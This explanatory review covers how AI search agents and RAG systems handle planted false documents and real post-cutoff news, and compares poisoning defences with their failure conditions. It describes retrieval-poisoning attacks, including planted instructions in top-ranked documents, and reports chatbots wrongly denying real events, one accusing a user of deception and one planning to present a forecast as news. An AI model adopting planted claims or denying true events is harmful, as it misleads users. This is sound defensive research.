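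Timing had the largest effect. Fewer than half of the reports adopted the false conclusion when false documents appeared in the first search, which left the agent time to find contrary evidence, but most did when the documents appeared after the last search. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research can challenge or displace misleading evidence. Displacement is less reassuring than a challenge, because an agent can lose track of a false claim among newer material without checking it.

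The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. Its adoption rate fell from 54% for high-authority publishers to 46% for medium and 8% for low, a much larger drop than in the open-source programs. It was also more sensitive to the number of documents, with a rate of 27% for one and 54% for three. But the researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local sources. An agent may reasonably trust files that a user has provided more than pages it finds online, so these rates may not apply to false web pages.

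### Models that flag a document and still adopt its conclusion

Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models, each with a search tool, all classified it as misleading. Three of the five also ran the agents. Although these three had classified every document as misleading when asked, they endorsed the documents' conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports in the main comparison.

This result resembles Pradhan and Goley's finding that models could identify many impossible statistics as reviewers but often gave them weight in a discussion, and it also has a similar weakness. The researchers revised any document that at least one of the five models had classified as real, but they don't report how often the models would call a true document misleading. A model that called everything misleading would have passed this filter. However, the agents could also search, so they had a way to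 check the claims.

The researchers tested two defences that add checking to DeerFlow, which adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of its reports without them. The first was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source, or several independent and reliable ones, supported it. This lowered the rate to between 37% and 57%. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, which lowered the rate to between 20% and 58%.

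Together, the defences lowered the rate to as low as 15% with one model. But with Intern-S1-Pro the rate was still 62%, slightly higher than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. Zhu and colleagues report only how often false conclusions survived, so the defences may also have removed true ones.

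### The hot-dog article

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested public search products with an article he wrote in 20 minutes for his personal website. The article was about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes his report that less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating his claims. Although that title refers to training data, the speed suggests that these products found the page by searching and hadn't learned it in training.

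Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled, but this is only one informal test, and it doesn't show why Claude did better. Claude may have judged the page well, or its search may not have found it.

Some answers from the other chatbots mentioned that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. They shouldn't have, because a hoaxer can add that statement as easily as an honest writer.

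In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain told Pierre-Louis that Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later published a rival article naming herself as champion, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false.

Germain had also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described the feats of a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

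### Questions that only one page answers

Most planted documents compete with true ones, but Germain's did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for search interest in the topic, which makes the topic easy to dominate. A search for the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists was almost certain to find his article, and the models had learned nothing in training that contradicted it. The test therefore shows whether a product can judge a single source and convey how weak it is, but not how it chooses between sources.

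This source was very weak because its author was writing about himself. Suppose the championship was real, any of 1,000 journalists could have won it, and the author has a 60% chance of being reliable. If he were a stranger who would name a journalist at random when unreliable, his claim would raise the probability that it was true from 0.001 to 0.6 under Bovens and Hartmann's formula, as in the lottery example. But an unreliable author who wants to promote himself will always name himself, so *a* is 1 and the probability rises only to 0.0025.

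The lack of other pages is also evidence, because an international championship would normally leave traces such as results, photographs or local news reports. If a real championship had a 5% chance of leaving no traces and an invented one had a 95% chance, finding none would divide the odds that the championship took place by 19.

A good answer would say that the only ranking available is on Germain's website, that he put himself first, and that no other source mentions the championship. This is more useful than a refusal because it tells users what evidence exists and lets them judge it.

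Many true facts, such as a small shop's opening hours, also appear on only one page. The shop's own website is a good source for its hours because the owner has no reason to lie about them. A fair test of search products would therefore mix such facts with self-promotional claims.

### Google's response and a fictional oil company

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Companies have a motive to exploit it. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category cited a company's own list that ranked that company first. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026), a Google spokesperson said in April that the company knew about low-quality lists of this kind and had robust protections against common forms of manipulation.

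PPC Land (2026) reports that Google updated its spam policies on 15 May to state that spam includes attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower in the results or disappear from them. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. These penalties can stop the search step from retrieving a bad page, but they don't change how the model weighs a page that is retrieved.

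ProPublica found a more elaborate fake while investigating a Texas businessman. The website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals described a business with more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil. The businessman had legally incorporated the company, but everything on the website appears to be fictional. Google's AI Overview still described the business as real, and for another search it listed the company among the recent winners of an industry award.

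Google replied that there might not be any high-quality information to show for such uncommon search terms. That explains why the search found a bad page, but not why the answer presented it as reliable. The same article cites a New York Times report on an analysis that found AI Overviews accurate about nine times out of ten, though Google told the Times that the analysis had "serious holes". Even if that average is right, the error rate could be much higher on obscure questions.

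The reporters exposed the website with simple checks. They searched for the executives and found no trace of them. They looked up the Texas phone numbers and found the same ones listed for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctors' office. The site's registration showed that it was created that year, and its code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder. A research agent with web access could make all of these checks, and a tester could read its search log to see whether the agent made any before vouching for the company.

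## Testing belief in real events after the training cutoff

The search products in the hot-dog test repeated a false claim that nothing in their training contradicted. They can also make the opposite error and deny a real event because it contradicts what the model learned. Three failures can look much the same to a user:

| Failure | What happens | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The model answers from memory | The log shows no search |
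| Rejection | The model reads accurate reports but keeps its prior answer | The log shows the reports, and the answer denies the event |
| Hypothetical acceptance | The model uses the reports but treats them as fiction, a forecast or a test | The reasoning calls the event hypothetical, or later answers ignore it |

A fix for one may do nothing for the others. More searching won't help a model that dismisses whatever it finds.

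### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early on Saturday 3 January 2026. An Associated Press story by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026), timestamped 8:35 am Eastern time on Fortune's site, reported the strike and the US announcement of the capture. A little before 9 am, Wired asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the search product Perplexity, why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro.

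Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired's report that ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

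CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center, attributes the wrong answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search, whereas Wired called them expected behaviour because models know nothing after their training cutoff. The cutoff for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024, but when the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and computing power, so these products use an automatic process to decide which questions need it, and the companies don't disclose how that process works. Perplexity's spokesperson similarly told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources.

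Marcus instead thinks OpenAI patched ChatGPT, because he found its answer corrected a couple of hours later and says companies do this whenever an embarrassing error appears. He offers no direct evidence of a patch, and the growing news coverage could also have made the system more likely to search. The Tow Center's explanation seems more plausible, but it is still an inference from two answers. A log from the first morning would show whether ChatGPT skipped the search or searched and rejected what it found.

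A good answer that day also had to reject fake photographs of the capture while accepting that the capture had happened. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that AI tools had produced some of the viral pictures of Maduro under armed guard.

### Same-day news with search

The Maduro answers were probably not typical of search products in early 2026. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over 14 days in February. All the questions came from same-day reporting by six BBC regional services. The best scores were 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0% for Grok 4 and 93.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*.

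These were multiple-choice questions about details such as figures, places and named sources. The true answer was always among the options, so a model could pick it without accepting that the event had happened. The scores show that the best products could find the news, but they are little evidence of how often a product denies an event when a user asks about it directly.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked models neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In most of them the model accepted something false, as expected in a test built around suspect claims, but in a few it rejected something true. Grok claimed that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, even after Full Fact had published its article. Full Fact doesn't give the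 total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through developer access instead of the products most people use, and Google added that its models in the test were out of date.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes how the model rejected his statement that it was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, which quotes Karpathy's post, adds that the model dismissed his repeated attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the training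 data ran only through 2024 and the model had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could go online.

Some doubt was reasonable while the only evidence came from a user, who could have typed or edited anything. But the claim that a year had passed was not itself suspicious. People almost always use a model after its training has ended, often a year or more later, so its default estimate of the date should be later than anything in its training data.

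Users had reported similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 that April. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed dates from 2025 to a faulty system clock. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, it treated a document with citations from early 2025 as a possible future scenario.

Models can still doubt that recent events are real after searching for them. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, gives examples from Gemini 3 Pro's visible reasoning. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the news pages as satire or an alternate reality. In another example, it treated its search results as a simulation and the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested.

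The blogger found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so for simple questions the main problem was wasted effort. A request for the most surprising events of 2026 was riskier, because Gemini's reasoning included a plan to write a forecast framed as current news, and a reader might not be able to tell such a forecast from a report. These examples come from one user, so they don't show how often this happens.

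### How sound reasoning can lead to disbelief

A model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reject real news if it starts from bad assumptions. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each outlet independently reports it with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.001 if it didn't. One report has a likelihood ratio of 900, which raises the probability to 47%. A second report raises it to 99.9%.

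Now suppose the model also gives a 5% chance that someone has staged the whole context, and that a staged context would always include the reports. The probability of seeing one report is then

- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905 if the event happened
- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051 if it didn't

The ratio is only about 18, so the event's probability rises to just under 2%, while the model's probability that the context is staged rises to about 97%. A surprising report can lower trust in its source, and here that loss of trust extends to everything the model reads.

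| Initial chance that the context is staged | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 45% | 89% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

More reports don't raise the probability in the lower rows because one stager could have written them all. However many there are, their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of staging, which is 20 when that chance is 5%. A second report even lowers the probability slightly, since a real outlet sometimes misses a story and this stager never does.

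A 5% suspicion is far too high for ordinary use, where most search results are genuine. It isn't absurd, though, because researchers routinely give models invented articles, records and search results, as the DRNOISE test of research agents did.

A mistaken date can lower a model's prior for anything that takes time to happen. If the chance of a capture was 1 in 1,000 each month, a model that thinks one month has passed since its cutoff should start at 0.1%. Sixteen months actually passed between September 2024 and January 2026, so the prior should be 1.6%. A single report would then raise it to 94% if staging were impossible.

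Being wrong about the current date also raises the probability a model gives to staging. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the year is 2026 and a 0.5% chance that someone has staged a page with a 2026 date. When it reads such a page, the chance of staging rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If it had started with a 50% chance that the year was 2026, the chance of staging would be 1%.

### What models get wrong about their own cutoff

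Models do not reliably identify when their training ended. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measures the cutoff by testing models on news events. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, that nobody could have reliably answered before the event. One question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and a statistical procedure searches for dates at which the average score drops sharply.

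| Model | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff detected | Cutoff the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | late 2024 | November 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | September 2023 | July 2024 |

Both models placed their cutoff at least a year too early. A model that reasons from such a date will underestimate how much could have changed.

The cutoff can be gradual. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined to answer 95% of the questions about later events, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and so often attempted questions whose answers it was very unlikely to know.

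van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. They asked for the year directly, and they also had the model continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" to find the year at which "was" gives way to "is" or "will". In chat models, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data. That default guarantees that genuine news will eventually look like it comes from the future.

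### Genuine news that models call fabricated

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) provides the clearest test of recent models on genuine articles. It studies systems that forecast markets and other events from news, using five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Before the experiments, Zhang and Stadie asked each model about 20 dated events from 2026 without giving it any documents, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

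When the researchers asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models answered yes for 97.9% of the fabricated passages and 45.7% of the genuine ones. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20% to 68% between models. The models could partly tell the two apart, but their flags would be of little practical use. If one news article in a hundred were fabricated, only about 2% of the articles they flagged would be fabricated.

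The question itself may make models more likely to doubt a passage, as a request to find errors does. The models may also have relied partly on how surprising a passage was or how it was written. A language model wrote the fabricated passages, each about an invented event that favoured a particular forecast, while much genuine news is routine.

Although the models could call real news fake when asked, they still relied on fake news in their forecasts when they weren't asked whether it was real. When the prompt included a fabricated article, they reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it, about three times the rate for a genuine article in the same position.

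### Fact-checking with evidence from after the cutoff

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested whether accurate evidence overcomes this kind of disbelief. They collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's current events page. All the events came after the models' cutoffs, and they kept only claims that the models judged wrongly without evidence. They then gave the models the references Wikipedia cites and asked again for a verdict.

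The second column of figures comes from a separate set of older claims, which the model judged correctly and consistently until the researchers gave it false evidence.

| Model | True new claims still judged wrongly | Correct answers lost to false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 28% |
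| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

The second column suggests that Llama3-8B scored so well in the first because it accepted most of what it read. The set of new events contains no false claims, so a model that accepted every claim would get a perfect score. Phi-4 scored badly in both columns. It had consistently judged 95% of the new claims false before it saw any evidence, and correct evidence changed only about a quarter of its verdicts.

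Sun and colleagues conclude that models accept new facts more readily than corrections to old ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 did the reverse. The conclusion also rests partly on odds of 9.23 for GPT-4o-mini, which don't fit the reported acceptance rate of 68%, equivalent to odds of 2.15. The models are also old now. The large spread between models given the same correct evidence is still useful.

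### Pairing real events with invented ones

A better test would pair each real event with an equally surprising invented one. The tester first has to confirm that the model doesn't know the real event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) did this by asking GPT-4o-mini when each of 20 events occurred, what it knew about them and how confident it was. It judged only eight of them to be unknown to the model. These self-reports are weak evidence, because a model trained to decline questions about recent events may still have learned something about them. A safer check would also require the model to guess, and drop any event on which its guesses beat chance.

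The tester can match real and invented events for surprise by asking the model, without documents, how probable each event is, then pairing those that get similar answers. For example, the real capture of one head of state might be paired with the invented capture of another. The reports of both events should have the same length, style and kind of publisher.

This creates a difficulty, because two perfectly matched reports give the model no way to tell which is true. What should separate them is the other evidence available:

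| What the model has | Best response to the real event | Best response to the invented event |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with no search | It can't confirm the event, which may have happened since training | The same |
| One article pasted in by the user | A moderate rise in probability | The same rise |
| Search results supplied by the tester | Accept it, as several independent outlets report it | Doubt it, as only one unknown site reports it |
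| A search tool the model may use | Search, then accept | Search, then doubt |

The last two rows distinguish a model that rejects good reports from one that never looks for them. Some of the real events should be so recent that most pages still give the old answer, because a method that favors the most common answer would suppress the new fact. To detect hypothetical acceptance, the tester can then give the model a task that depends on the event without mentioning it, such as listing South America's current presidents.

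*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) has a measure suitable for scoring these tests. It pairs real and fictional entities of the same type, such as two minerals, and subtracts the average probability of "real" for the fictional ones from the average for the real ones. This cancels out a general tendency to answer "real". For example, if a model gives real events 60% and invented ones 20%, the difference is 40 points. A prompt that raised these to 90% and 65% would make the model accept more real events but reduce the difference to 25 points.

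Many chat models automatically receive the current date in the system prompt, hidden text placed before the user's message. This date has to stay fixed throughout the test. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date for six models on four standard tests that don't depend on it. Changing the date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, although overall accuracy moved by only about 2 percentage points. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. On a 200-question test, that is about nine answers, which could be mistaken for the effect of a new prompt. None of the eleven evaluation programs they audited fixes the date by default.

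### Giving the model a date, provenance and a reason to search

Developers could address the failure the Tow Center describes by instructing a model to search before it denies any event that could have happened since its cutoff. If the model can't search, it should give its cutoff and say that it can't confirm the event. The extra searches take time and money, but a rule limited to denials would trigger relatively few.

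If a model searches and then rejects what it finds, the system prompt could state both today's date and the training cutoff, since models misjudge both. A reply to *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests also telling the model to expect surprises, as a person would after months without news. That advice could also make the model more likely to believe surprising falsehoods, so it needs testing on the invented events too.

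Giving a model the date helps only if the model trusts it, and Gemini treated one date as a sign that it was being tested. The date may also have only a superficial effect. In van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, a system prompt changed the year a model stated in 94.6% of cases but the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. They didn't test whether this mismatch makes a model doubt the news, and Zahran and colleagues' tasks didn't involve recent events.

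Recording each page's provenance addresses the suspicion of staging more directly. The software that runs the search can log the page's address and the time it fetched the page, in a part of the prompt that neither users nor websites can write to. If that reduced the chance of staging from 5% to 0.01%, two reports would raise the probability of the event in the earlier example to 89% instead of 1.6%. The record would confirm only where a page came from. Germain's hot-dog article would have an accurate record, and the model would still have to judge whether to believe it.

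## Weighing sources at the time of answering

A system that has the source of each page also needs a way to set how much each page counts. A developer can add one without retraining the model by changing the prompt, removing documents before they reach the model, or combining several answers.

### Instructions and credibility labels

Telling the model to assess its sources takes the least computation of any method, since it adds a few words to the prompt and no model calls. It works only if the model can judge sources and the instruction makes it act on that judgement. The "Bayesian" prompt in Learn2Discern improved source discernment but made models abandon more correct answers, and Pradhan and Goley's checklist also made some models trust valid statistics less.

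In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested prompts meant to produce more balanced answers. They gave three models 100 questions along with web pages that disagreed, and split each answer into individual claims. Another model then labelled every page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. The score is the share of claims with at least one supporting page and one contradicting page, so lower is better. A page that supports only part of a claim counts as support, which rewards answers that mention exceptions.

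| Model | Standard prompt | "Balanced" prompt | "Super-balanced" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The largest gain was under two points, and the stronger prompt made Qwen3-32B worse. Even a large gain wouldn't show that a model weighs sources well, because an answer that hedges between a health agency and a planted page can score as well as one that hedges between two good studies.

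A builder can instead judge the sources outside the model. The system looks up each publisher in a table of ratings, writes "high credibility" or "low credibility" beside the passage, and asks the model the question as usual. This takes little work once the table exists, and the earlier tests suggest that models respond more to credibility stated in words than to a publisher's name. But in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) object that obscure sources have no reputation to look up and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model may also ignore the labels unless its developer has trained it to use them.

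### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Filters remove suspicious documents before the model weighs them. The safest place to filter would be the collection itself, where the system could check who supplied each document. Few researchers work on this. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack studies plant text before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 defence studies act mainly at that stage. Most filters therefore have to recognise planted text by its wording or by comparing it with other texts.

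*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RAGMask, that hides a few words of a document at a time and measures how far the document's match to the question drops. If the drop is large, the system deletes those words and ranks the documents again. This takes fairly little compute because it uses only the small retrieval model. The researchers tested it on irrelevant documents with text added to get them retrieved, but a well-written false article on the right subject doesn't need added text.

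Two other methods, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, use the model's own knowledge. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the documents with what it remembers. TrustRAG looks for features typical of planted text before it uses the model's knowledge. Both need extra model calls, and Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-RAG* that both methods become unreliable when the model knows too little about the subject to recognise a false text.

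RAGSentinel, from Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), looks for agreement among the documents instead:

1. A small separate model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system records how each document changes that model's internal numbers.
2. The system subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic.
3. It finds the centre of the remaining changes, discards documents far from it, and keeps at most half of those retrieved.
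4. The main model answers once, from the documents that are left.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the documents are false and that false ones change the internal numbers differently from true ones. Quan and colleagues prove that it removes every planted document when the two kinds are far enough apart, but they don't claim that this holds for every false document. With two planted documents among ten, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time. With about four or more planted documents, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

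Tan and colleagues' own method, PRA-RAG, compares combinations of documents and picks one near the centre of the majority. On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved texts planted, it reached 71% accuracy, and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. Its guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be free of planted text. If two of ten texts are planted, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean. If three are planted, only 21 pairs are clean, so the guarantee no longer holds even though seven of the ten texts are genuine.

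Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, start from nearly the opposite idea, that documents which agree too closely are suspicious. Their system retrieves twice as many documents as usual, drops near-duplicates, and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the group that best combines relevance to the question, size and closeness. With five texts planted by PoisonedRAG's method, the average results for six models were:

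| Question set | Accuracy | Attack success | Genuine documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88% | 1% | 6% |
| HotpotQA | 88% | 4% | 3% |
| MS-MARCO | 86% | 8% | 10% |

A response can count toward both accuracy and attack success here, because each measure includes any response that contains the relevant phrase. Under another attack, GPT-5 scored 99% accuracy and 13% attack success on the same questions, so at least 12% of its responses contained both the correct answer and the attacker's.

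GuardRAG deletes only groups of three or more documents, so a single planted text, such as CorruptRAG's, stays in unless it is grouped with genuine documents. GuardRAG can also delete genuine documents that resemble each other, such as several newspapers' edited versions of one agency report, because it is designed to remove groups of similar, relevant documents.

### Answering from each passage alone, then voting

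When a model reads all the passages together, one planted passage can affect how it treats the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), prevents this by keeping the passages apart:

1. The system splits the passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know".
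3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
4. It discards the rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the others without seeing the passages.

A planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, however often it repeats the keyword. For multiple-choice questions, the system counts votes. Another version combines the groups' probabilities for each next word, which similarly limits a planted passage's influence.

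Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, three of them planted to support the same false answer. If the other seven all support the true answer, it wins by seven votes to three. But if only two of them do and the other five are irrelevant, the false answer wins by three votes to two. The second case could easily happen, since the CorruptRAG paper found fewer than three relevant texts in the top five for most of the questions it checked.

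For some questions, RobustRAG can provide a certificate, which is a proof that an attacker who plants up to a given number of passages cannot make the system answer wrongly. If the system takes a simple vote, the correct answer's lead among the genuine passages must be larger than the number of planted passages. For example, if all seven genuine passages support the correct answer, three planted passages cannot change the result. If the genuine passages split five to two, three planted ones could force a tie, so there is no certificate.

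The certificate holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The tester has to know the right answer and which passages are genuine, though, so certificates can be used to measure a system on a test set but not to guarantee its answer to a live question.

Xiang and colleagues gave Mistral 7B ten passages for each question in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. With the RobustRAG defence, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly when there was no attack, and was guaranteed to answer at least 38% correctly whatever a single planted passage contained. In an actual PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage, it answered 72% correctly and the attack succeeded on 15% of questions. Without the defence, it answered 16% correctly and the attack succeeded on 80%. The guaranteed figure is much lower than the measured accuracy because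 it allows for the worst possible attack. It fell to zero when half of the passages were planted.

RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in these tests. Ten separate calls take less than ten times as long because each reads only one passage.

Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that RobustRAG works only if single passages contain the whole answer and the search finds enough of them. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts, and when Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on them without an attack, it lowered accuracy from 71–76% to 55–57%. Putting several passages in each group helps with such questions, but then one planted passage can spoil a whole group.

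### Accuracy beside attack success

Quan and colleagues compared several of these methods using one planted document among ten. The table shows their PoisonedRAG results, averaged over three question sets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. CrAM adjusts the model's attention to each document according to a credibility score. The times are for Natural Questions.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Seconds per question |
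|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76% | 50% | 43% | 0.5 |
| CrAM | 73% | 57% | 34% | 1.2 |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 69% | 16% | 2.3 |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% | 2.8 |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% | 3.2 |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% | 1.0 |

RAGSentinel had by far the lowest attack success rate, but TrustRAG gave more correct answers both with and without an attack. Under attack, roughly 27% of RAGSentinel's answers were neither correct nor the attacker's, compared with 11% of TrustRAG's. RAGSentinel may be the better choice where a planted answer would do much more harm than an ordinary mistake or a refusal, but accuracy matters more for most other uses.

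These question sets date from 2016 to 2019, so the models may have memorised many of the answers, which favours methods that rely on memory. AstuteRAG did much worse on RealtimeQA in tests by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025). When the top-ranked document contained an instruction to give a false answer, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy with AstuteRAG fell from 66% to 3%, while without any defence it fell only from 64% to 48%. Missing knowledge can't fully explain this, because AstuteRAG's accuracy with the same model also fell from 62% to 9% on Natural Questions.

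### Votes weighted by source

A simple vote gives an anonymous blog as much say as a statistics office. For independent sources and a yes/no question, Bayes' rule gives the correct weights. If a source is right with probability *r*, its "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by *r*/(1−*r*), and its "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + (weights of sources saying yes) − (weights of sources saying no)

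where each source's weight is ln(*r*/(1−*r*)). A 90% source has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a 60% source has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.405. One 90% source therefore outweighs five 60% sources (2.03) but not six (2.43). A source that is usually wrong has a negative weight.

If there are *m* possible answers and a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, its weight becomes ln((*m*−1)*r*/(1−*r*)). Agreement then counts for more, because two independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

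Hwang and colleagues' system, RA-RAG, estimates the weights itself. The model first answers a set of test questions using each source separately, and the system treats the majority answer to each question as correct. A source's estimated reliability is the share of its answers that match the majority. The system then repeats the vote, weighting sources by their estimated reliability, and updates the estimates until they settle. To answer a real question, it consults the most reliable sources that have relevant information and takes a weighted vote.

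In one example, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of the television series *Shameless* and one gave November 2017. A majority vote would have chosen 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 26% and 32% and the third's at 89%, so it correctly chose 2017.

RA-RAG calculates a source's weight by multiplying the number of sources by that source's estimated reliability and subtracting one, instead of using the logarithmic weights. With nine sources, a 90% reliable source gets a weight of 7.1 and a 60% source gets 4.4, so two 60% sources would outvote one 90% source. This is a serious error on a yes/no question, where outvoting the 90% source should take six 60% sources. It matters less on an open question with many possible wrong answers, where two matching answers are strong evidence.

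Stopping at the four most reliable relevant sources keeps the number of extra model calls manageable. With 1,000 sources, this took about nine calls per question, compared with 1,000 for consulting them all, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The greater danger is that reliability is estimated only from agreement among sources. Suppose five of nine sources always give the same false answer to yes/no test questions, and the other four are right 90% of the time. The false answer wins every vote in the first round. The five false sources then get an estimated reliability of 100% and a weight of 8, while the other four get 10% and a weight of −0.1. Further rounds produce the same false answers. Checking some answers against known facts would expose these five sources, but it wouldn't catch a site that is accurate on ordinary questions and lies only about its own product.

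ReliabilityRAG, the method Shen and colleagues propose, judges reliability by the search engine's ranking. The model answers from each document separately, a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. The model then writes its final answer from the full text of the documents in that set.

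With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, this barely changed accuracy when there was no attack (66.0%, compared with 66.6%). When the top-ranked document contained a planted instruction, accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 31.2% for undefended RAG and 57.6% for RobustRAG. It also did much better than RobustRAG at writing biographies, which need more of the text than a list of keywords.

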